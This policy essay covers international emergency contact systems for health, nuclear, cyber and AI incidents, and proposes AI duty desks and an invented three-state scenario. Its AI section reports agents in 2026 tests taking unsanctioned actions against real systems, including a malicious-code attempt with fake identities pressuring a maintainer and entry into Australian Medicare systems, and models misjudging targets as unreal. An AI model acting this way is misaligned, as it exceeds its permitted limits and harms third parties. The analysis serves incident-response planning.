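After the 2013–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, a review found deficiencies in how national focal points worked. WHO later asked for a wider study. *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson and colleagues, 2021) drew on 25 interviews and 105 online survey responses. Some focal points reported that WHO could not reach their offices at all times, although being reachable is the most basic thing the Regulations require of them. Others lacked suitable information technology.

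International contact was otherwise fairly good. In a worldwide survey in 2019, 96 per cent of focal points said they knew how to reach their counterpart at WHO, and many described strong links with focal points in other countries. They had more difficulty within their own countries. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (2021), based on work completed just before the COVID-19 pandemic, concluded that focal points needed more authority, capacity, training and resources to report quickly.

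An office can have a night shift, a working telephone and a legal deadline, and still depend on people who have no duty to give it information. For example, if a laboratory run by the agriculture ministry finds a dangerous virus in poultry, the focal point in the health ministry cannot report the virus until it learns of the finding, and it may have no right to see the laboratory's database. Even if it does learn of the finding, a minister may want to weigh the effect on exports before the World Health Organization is notified. The duty officer has to keep track of the deadline, although it binds the state as a whole.

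The Western Pacific exercises support this. The 2023 scenario was a radiological event, which falls mostly outside a health ministry's expertise, yet only 52 per cent of participants consulted other agencies, the lowest share in the nine years for which figures exist. Since 91 per cent of participants still notified WHO, some must have reported the event without first speaking to the colleagues who understood it best.

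In June 2024 WHO's members amended the Regulations to also require each country to have a National IHR Authority, which coordinates how the country implements the Regulations. Resolve to Save Lives (2025), a public health organisation, links the change to focal points' difficulty working with other sectors and their limited access to information systems. A country may give the authority's role to its existing focal point or to a separate body. A separate body with more standing could get other ministries to cooperate between outbreaks. During an outbreak, though, the focal point might also have to consult that body before sending anything, unless the two have agreed beforehand who decides.

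### The first days of COVID-19

WHO first learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, from a public notice on the website of the city's health commission. According to its chronology of the pandemic, WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, although the International Health Regulations allow 24 hours for a reply.

The delay of about a day was short and fell on a public holiday. The omissions from the answer mattered more. Chinese officials reported 44 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause. The Associated Press later found that government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before the authorities released it. Other countries needed the genome to develop tests.

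Chinese officials received WHO's request and answered it, and nothing suggests that WHO had trouble finding the right telephone number. The delay arose among more senior officials, who decided what the laboratories could publish and what the country would tell others. No communication test would have detected it.

The duty did have some effect. The Regulations set a deadline, so the two dates show that China missed it, and WHO had a legal basis for asking before China had notified it of anything. If WHO cannot get a government to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, the Regulations also allow it to share what it knows with other states. The UN cyber directory sets no deadline for governments to reply.

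### A cyber channel through the nuclear centres

The *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin* of 17 June 2013 announced cooperation on threats from information technology. An accompanying White House document, *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*, sets out three channels, each for a different level of urgency.

At the lowest level, the two countries' response teams would regularly share technical data on malware that seemed to come from the other's territory. For incidents of national concern, either government could send a formal inquiry through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1987 to exchange information about nuclear forces. If a crisis followed, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator could talk to the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council over a secure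 voice line built into the two leaders' existing hotline.

Using the nuclear centres avoided most of the problems that make a contact list unreliable over time. Officers staff them at all hours because arms control requires it, and routine notifications show both sides that the link works. Messages also arrive over a government line, as they do on the OSCE's Communications Network.

The American centre is in the State Department, while the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. An American question about a suspected Russian military operation therefore goes first to the ministry whose own forces may have carried it out. This may be efficient if the ministry wants to prevent an escalation, but it is a problem if the ministry would rather not find out what happened.

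The agreement was political, and the White House's description contains no deadline for a reply. It presents the centres as a way for each country to make inquiries of the other's "competent authorities", so the duty officers relay questions and others decide on the answers. According to a later note on a bilateral working group, archived by The American Presidency Project, officials were still discussing how to put the measures into effect. The United States suspended the group's parent commission in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. The centres continued to operate because their main work did not depend on the commission.

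The best-known use came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election. According to later accounts by American officials, the United States sent a message through the centres about hostile activity from servers in Russia against election systems, and warned that interference would be unacceptable. Russia confirmed receipt the next day but did not reply in substance until after the election, when it denied the accusation.

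The channel worked as a communication link, since the message reached the right government and the sender knew it within a day, faster than the UN's ping tests require. But the United States wanted an answer before the election, and no rule required one. In 2018 American prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence, with hacking during the campaign. If the charges are right, the ministry that received the message was in charge of the people the message was about.

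It is harder to judge whether the warning did any good. No large attack disrupted the voting on election day, but Russia may never have planned one. The message was also more a warning than an inquiry, and Washington had publicly blamed Russia three weeks earlier, so a denial was the most likely reply. That denial does not show how the channel would work if Washington did not know who was responsible for an incident.

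The White House abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator in 2018, so the voice line lost the American official for whom the two governments had designed it. In April 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Oleg Khramov of Russia's Security Council said that Washington had closed its channel for talks on cyber security. But the nuclear centres were still working in November 2024, when Russia used them to give the United States about half an hour's notice before it fired a new type of missile at Ukraine. The same link could carry a question about malware if both governments still wanted to use it for that.

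### What a duty to answer changes

| | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks | US–Russia cyber link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Treaty | Binding regulations | Political agreement |
| Staffing | Continuous, at the warning points | Reachable at all times, though some focal points are not | Duty officers at both centres |
| Deadline | "Forthwith", with no number of hours | 48 hours to assess and 24 to notify; 24 to answer WHO | None in the 2013 announcement |
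| Testing | ConvEx exercises; 42% of contacts confirmed in 2024 | Exercises; in the Western Pacific, 99% by email and 64% by telephone | Regular arms control messages |
| Authority | Competent authorities can speak for the state | Often too little | Officers relay messages to others |

The US–Russia cyber link has the weakest legal duty of the three systems but may well have the most dependable desk. Both governments need the nuclear risk reduction centres every week for something they care about, while a health or radiation contact may wait years for a serious call. Regular use seems to do more than a legal duty to keep a contact reachable. A cyber directory could get some of this benefit by listing a duty desk that already exists for another purpose, such as a foreign ministry's operations centre, and leaving its staff to find the specialist.

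A legal duty also helps a health ministry persuade the treasury to pay for a night shift. It probably explains why WHO has contact details for nearly every country, while a third of the UN's members have not joined the cyber directory. And when the duty includes a 24-hour limit, a government that misses it has to explain itself, even if the only penalty is embarrassment.

Candour depends more on whether others can find out the truth anyway. By 2024, 51 states regularly shared radiation readings through an IAEA system, which makes a large release hard to hide for long. Outbreaks also eventually cross borders. When attackers launch a cyber attack through another country, independent evidence is less likely to contradict that country's government, because the best evidence is often on a server that only that government can inspect.

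Nuclear and health rules mainly require the state with the problem to report it, whereas in a cyber dispute the victim makes the call and the state that has to answer may be under suspicion. The closest parallel is a request from WHO to verify a report. Governments have authorised WHO to make these requests, so a ministry can answer without seeming to give in to a rival. No organisation has that role for cyber incidents, so a government that wants an answer has to ask in its own name.

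## What a directory would need in an AI emergency

An AI emergency is a fast-moving incident, caused or carried out by an AI system, that harms or threatens more than one state. A hospital or power company hit by one may mistake it for an ordinary cyberattack, so the first call abroad would probably go to the cyber contacts that governments already list. But the people who can stop the system may work for the company that developed it, possibly in a country that neither the caller nor the recipient has considered.

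Whom to call, and what to ask for, depends on whether someone is using an AI system to attack, the system has gone beyond its instructions, or someone has stolen it.

### Attackers who use AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and an attacker can direct one to break into a network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether people could misuse new models in this way. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), ordinary good security practice is still the most effective response, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has issued guidance on preparing for AI's growing cyber abilities.

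The existing directories suit this kind of emergency fairly well, because it has a human culprit, a server and a question about whether a government is involved. The main change is likely to be speed. Requests about internet addresses can already arrive too late, as France found, and faster attackers would make this more common.

An official also needs to find out what kind of model the attacker is using. If it is a commercial model that runs on the developer's computers, the developer can close the attacker's account. If the attacker has downloaded an open model, there is no account to close, so somebody has to disconnect the machines it runs on. The directories list government offices, so in either case the contact still has to find the right company.

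### Agents that go beyond their instructions

In July 2026 AISI was testing how well several models could break into simulated networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI later counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 test runs. Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, took 17 of them, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

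The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security staff noticed it only on the 28th. They then ended all the test runs within an hour, which they could do because AISI controlled the machines and knew who was running the test. A foreign government investigating the same activity would have seen only invented people and traffic that hid its origin.

AISI notified GitHub, the American platform that hosts the project, and contacted other affected parties. Its post does not mention a notice to any foreign government. There may have been little reason to send one, since the incident caused no harm. But people in many countries can install open-source software, so harm could have spread across borders if the maintainer had been less careful.

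Two investigations followed in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. AISI (2026) examined the incident as a failure of alignment, by which it means that a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. For the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

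Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents similar to AISI's. A mistake in another company's test environment had connected Anthropic's models to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in one incident, the model compromised a real website with the same name as its fictional target.

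A case in June clearly crossed a border. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia and the United States are close allies, but if the system had belonged to China's health ministry, officials in Beijing might have suspected American espionage and doubted a private company's explanation.

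In these cases, the answer to who is responsible may be that nobody ordered the attack. A government that did order it could also use this as a convenient excuse. The operator's instructions could help show whether anyone ordered the attack, if the operator or developer has kept them. Findings by Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that investigators should put much less weight on the agent's own account of its reasons.

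A rival government may also want an outsider to check the records. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks to investigate incidents at the company. An inquiry that long could eventually clear a government of suspicion, but it couldn't do so on the first night of an emergency.

### A stolen model

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer can't cut the thief off by closing an account. Neither AISI nor Anthropic described a theft in the incidents above. A call about a theft is most useful before anyone has used the model to do harm, even though the theft is not yet an AI emergency in the strict sense.

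There would be very little time. Suppose that a thief moves a file of two terabytes to a server abroad. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, making another copy takes

(2 × 10¹² × 8) / 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds

or about 27 minutes. Within the 48 hours that contacts have to answer a UN ping test, the thief could make 108 copies one after another.

The developer's government would be asking for help, and it might prefer not to, because asking a rival to seize the file would tell the rival that the file exists and where to find it. Such a request is better suited to trusted police or intelligence partners than to a directory open to any participating state.

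### The channels that exist in December 2026

The best-known channel for AI incidents is one that the United States and China have agreed to create. The two governments held an official AI dialogue in May 2024 and did not hold another for more than two years (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In May 2026 their presidents agreed to resume the dialogue. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The United States kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc 2026).

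Within a week both governments had announced the channel, but under different names. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote of "AI incidents" and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) of "AI-related incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments' texts, explains that this is President Trump's term for AI. A duty officer who doesn't know the term might think an "SI incident" is something much rarer than a misbehaving agent.

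It is not publicly known who will answer alerts on the incident channel. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first talks took place under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism, and China's commerce ministry announced them. If the same officials run the incident channel, an alert about a hospital would go to people who normally negotiate tariffs. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), so an incident with a military aspect could fall under either channel.

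EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent described the channel as a way to send rapid warnings of serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes found no public information on its staffing, on what counts as a reportable incident, or on what either side should do after an alert. A further exchange was due in November, but the governments had not announced a separate date by then.

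National AI institutes have their own international network, which began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. The network was founded for scientific work, such as comparing methods of testing models, and does not appear to have published an emergency contact. Its members could still be useful in an emergency because some already work closely with developers. AISI, for example, tests models from Anthropic and OpenAI with some safeguards switched off, which requires contacts at each company.

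Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice allows up to two days for a first report if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and up to five days for a serious cyber security breach, including the theft of a model. These limits suit a regulator's investigation but are too long for a hospital trying to stop an attack, and a victim outside the EU might never see the report.

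Mexico and South Korea argued at the United Nations in February 2025 that confidence-building measures should help address the risks of AI and other new technologies, Digital Watch reports. Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, who chairs the Global Mechanism, named AI as a priority area when she took office in March 2026. She was also co-chairing the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance at the time, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). Holding both roles gives her an unusual opportunity to connect AI governance with the Global Mechanism's work, but states have not agreed to add anything about AI to the directory.

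### Proposals for an AI hotline

Most published proposals concern the United States and China. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, used the Cold War as a model more than two years before the two governments agreed on a channel. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, prefer to start with a standing dialogue. They draw on an existing agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

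A hotline carries an urgent message, but the official who receives it may not understand what the sender wants. Regular meetings let the two sides settle that beforehand. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a similar case for talking regularly in *Before the first AI crisis*.

Others have focused on what should trigger a call. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries have not agreed which incidents to report to each other or how to react to a report, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends agreeing on how to define urgent safety concerns. ChinaTalk suggests a working group that starts with easy exchanges of information and moves on to closer technical and political cooperation.

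R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but warns that talks could move towards enforceable limits on American AI companies, which would help other countries catch up. A directory of emergency contacts doesn't restrict research, so the warning applies more to a shared definition of "serious incident", which a government could later use as a threshold for regulation.

A channel between the United States and China is a sensible place to start, since Xiao calls them the world's two leading AI powers. But it would not help a third country whose hospitals have stopped working.

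### An invented case: one agent and three states

Suppose a company in State A asks an AI agent to find cheaper medical supplies. The agent's program runs on machines the company rents from a cloud firm in State A, but the underlying model runs on its developer's computers in State C. At 1 a.m. on a Saturday, the agent breaks into a records system in State B, and a dozen hospitals lose access to patient files. The company did not ask for this, and nobody there is awake to notice.

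The table follows the case through the UN inquiry procedure, in which a state describes an incident to another state's contact and asks for information. The durations are invented. The last column assumes that each state has a prepared duty desk.

| Step | Without preparation | With duty desks |
|---|---|---|
| State B's technicians trace the traffic to State A | 2 h | 2 h |
| State B sends an inquiry | 15 min | 15 min |
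| Somebody in State A reads it | 8 h | 15 min |
| State A checks that the message is genuine | 1 h | 15 min |
| State A's contact finds the national response team | 2 h | None |
| The team reaches the cloud firm, which agrees to act | 3 h | 30 min |
| The firm suspends the machines and saves the logs | 30 min | 30 min |
| State A lets State B share the logs with State C | 2 h | None |
| State C's contact answers and reaches the developer | 4 h | 30 min |
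| The developer closes the account | 15 min | 15 min |
| Total | 23 h | 4 h 30 min |

Without preparation, the agent runs until midnight on Saturday. Investigating, writing the message and switching things off take three hours. Officials spend the other 20 hours sleeping, looking for colleagues, checking identities and seeking consent. Different assumptions would change the totals, but the delays arise where the UN procedure has no rule.

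The inquiry first stalls at the foreign ministry, the only contact State A has listed, because nobody there works at weekends. It stalls again once someone reads it, because the procedure has callers give a name and affiliation but does not explain how to verify them. The recipient therefore telephones State B's embassy. State B gets its first reply at about 12:15 p.m. on Saturday, nine hours after it wrote. All morning, its ministers have known only that the attack comes from State A and that State A has not answered.

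The reply could be just a promise to look into the matter, since the procedure requires nothing more of a recipient who cannot answer at once. State A's contact still has to find a technician, who has to find someone at the cloud firm with the authority to suspend a paying customer. Meanwhile, the agent has started using machines at a second firm, so it keeps running after the first firm suspends the account.

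The longest-lasting problem is that the procedure covers an exchange between two states, and this case involves three. State B does not learn that an AI model is involved until it sees the cloud firm's logs, almost 17 hours after the hospitals lost their files. It received the logs in confidence, and contacts are supposed to pass such information to third parties only by mutual consent. State B therefore needs State A's permission to show the logs to State C, with which it has to begin a second inquiry from the first step.

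Both contacts would easily have passed a UN ping test, which has a limit of 48 hours. State A's contact read the message after eight hours, and State C's took no more than four.

If the agent had run on an open model, no developer could have closed the account, so State B would have had to find every cloud firm whose machines the agent was using. State B would have needed another inquiry for each firm in a new country.

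### What the contacts would need

A few of the needs that follow from this invented case also appear in published proposals or in rules for other emergencies. The rest are inferences from the case alone.

| Need | Basis |
|---|---|
| Staff on duty at all hours | Existing rules for nuclear and health contacts; extending them to AI is an inference |
| Replies within hours | Bessent wants rapid warnings; the time limits suggested below are an inference |
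| Contacts who can reach developers and cloud firms | Inference, supported by AISI's work with GitHub |
| Authority to request a shutdown | Inference |
| Caller checks that withstand AI-forged voices | Inference |
| A backup channel | The OSCE has one, and a research institute is working on another; requiring one for AI is an inference |
| AI fields in the message template | States have asked for templates; the AI fields are an inference |
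| Unannounced tests | UNODA no longer announces exact dates; including companies is an inference |

Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 8,760 hours of work a year, or just over five staff if each works about 1,700 hours after holidays and illness. Few small states could spare five officials for a telephone that rarely rings, so an existing duty desk, perhaps in a police headquarters or a disaster agency, would have to take the calls. Its staff need not understand AI if they have a short list of people to call at any hour.

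Suitable time limits for the hospital case would be one hour for the state to confirm receipt and four hours for it to report what it has done so far. States that object to any expectation of a response could still set these limits for themselves and publish them, so that callers know when to try somewhere else.

Each state would need emergency numbers only for the cloud firms and developers on its own territory. Many countries have data centres but no leading developer, so their lists would be short. A national AI institute, if the state has one, could supply the developers' numbers. The companies would also have to keep somebody on duty, and a government could ask for this when it signs a contract with them or agrees to test their models.

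The contact needs permission to request a shutdown on the government's behalf at any hour, without first getting a minister's approval. They often won't need the power to order one, because a cloud firm can often suspend a customer who has broken its terms of service without waiting for a court. In the July incident, GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms, and worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind.

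Shutdown requests could also do harm. The rented machines might support another hospital, and an impostor who learned how the system worked could use it to take a rival's services offline. The contact should therefore ask for the narrowest step that would stop the agent, such as closing one account, and make sure the firm preserves its logs. Requests to disconnect a whole data centre should go to someone more senior.

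This danger makes it more important to check who is calling. The OSCE brings its contacts together partly because officials are more likely to trust a voice they know, but AI can now imitate that voice. The simplest defence is to hang up and ring the number in the directory, because someone who can fake an official's voice does not usually control the official's telephone. This fails if the entry is out of date or an impostor has changed it. For shutdown requests, the two desks could also use a code word that their embassies have exchanged in person.

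A backup channel matters if the incident has disabled the ordinary one, or if the attacker may be reading the ministry's email. OSCE members could use their encrypted Communications Network. CATALINK, a project of the institute that published the article by Kelly and colleagues, aims to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict. For now, most governments would have to rely on something simpler, such as a satellite telephone at the embassy, which they could list in the directory as a second number.

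At the UN session in February 2025, Mauritius, Thailand and Kazakhstan stressed the need for standard templates and protocols, Digital Watch reports. For an AI emergency, the form would need a few extra fields:

- whether the sender suspects an AI system, and on what evidence
- the model and its developer, if known
- where the agent is running and whether it is still active
- what the sender wants, such as saved logs, a suspended machine or a closed account
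- whether the recipient may forward the message to companies and other governments

The last field would have saved two hours in the invented case if State A's reply had included the same permission. None of the AI fields should be compulsory, since State B could have filled in almost none of them when it first wrote. The sender also should not have to decide whether the incident meets an agreed threshold. Shared criteria, of the kind LaRoche wants, would help governments decide when they must warn others about their own models, but a victim should be able to call without applying them.

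Tests would have to cover the whole chain. In the invented case, State A's contact must answer and reach the cloud firm, and State C's must answer and reach the developer. Suppose that each contact responds as often as in the UN ping test of December 2024, when 64 per cent replied in time, that each company responds 90 per cent of the time, and that failures are independent. The chance that all four links work is then

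0.64² × 0.9² ≈ 0.33

or about one in three, even with two days for each contact to reply. If State B writes to every contact that the other two states have listed, 82 per cent is a better figure for each state, and the result rises to about 54 per cent. An exercise that tests only the first email would miss half of the links. A better one would begin with a telephone call on an unannounced weekend night and end when a company's duty officer confirmed that the request had arrived, without switching anything off.

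### Extending the cyber directory or building a new one

The hospital case is a reason to extend the cyber directory rather than create a separate one for AI. For most of the day, State B thought it was dealing with an ordinary intrusion, so it would have had no reason to make its first call through an AI directory, however good that directory was.

Extending the directory to AI emergencies would also need little negotiation. An AI agent disabling hospitals would plainly be an "urgent or significant" cyber incident, so contacts can already write to each other about it. Some states have named more than two contacts, so a government could probably add its AI institute as a technical contact and publish its own reply times without waiting for a new agreement. Changing the common template would take longer, because states have not agreed even on the basic one.

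Members of a separate directory could choose contacts who understand AI and work on a secure line, and they could limit it to states that host major developers or data centres. They would also avoid the dispute over Russian requests and the EU's worry about giving the UN directory too many functions. But a small membership would leave out most of the states that could be victims, and a large one would take years to recruit, as it has for the cyber directory.

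Cost is a stronger objection to building a new system than to extending the existing directory. If all 125 states in the UN directory set up a separate five-person AI desk, they would need 625 officials. Using existing desks would still cost money, mainly for training and exercises, and UNODA has no dedicated budget for the extra tests.

A second directory would most burden small states such as Vanuatu, whose few officials already run several channels. It would also make it easier for governments to send contradictory messages, for instance if the cyber contact denied responsibility while the AI contact was still investigating.

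Secrecy is the best reason not to put everything into the cyber directory. More than a hundred governments can read it, so the emergency numbers of developers' security staff should stay with each national desk. A government that has lost a powerful model will also want to choose whom it tells, and neither the United States nor China is likely to discuss a theft through a UN directory. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests that the two countries could begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, although he warns that distrust could hold them back.

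This is again an inference, but the most practical arrangement is for states to make the first call about any disruptive incident through the cyber directory, and to use bilateral channels for thefts and private warnings about a model's behaviour. The directory and the bilateral channels would need to be linked, because the United States or China might learn through their bilateral channel that an agent was threatening hospitals in a third country. The government hosting the developer could then warn the affected state through the directory without revealing how the model worked.

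States could test this before agreeing to any of it. Canada has supported a second simulation for the UN contacts, and the scenario could involve an AI agent, a cloud firm and a developer in three different countries. The organisers would learn how long a contact takes to realise that another government needs to be involved if they did not tell participants about the third country.
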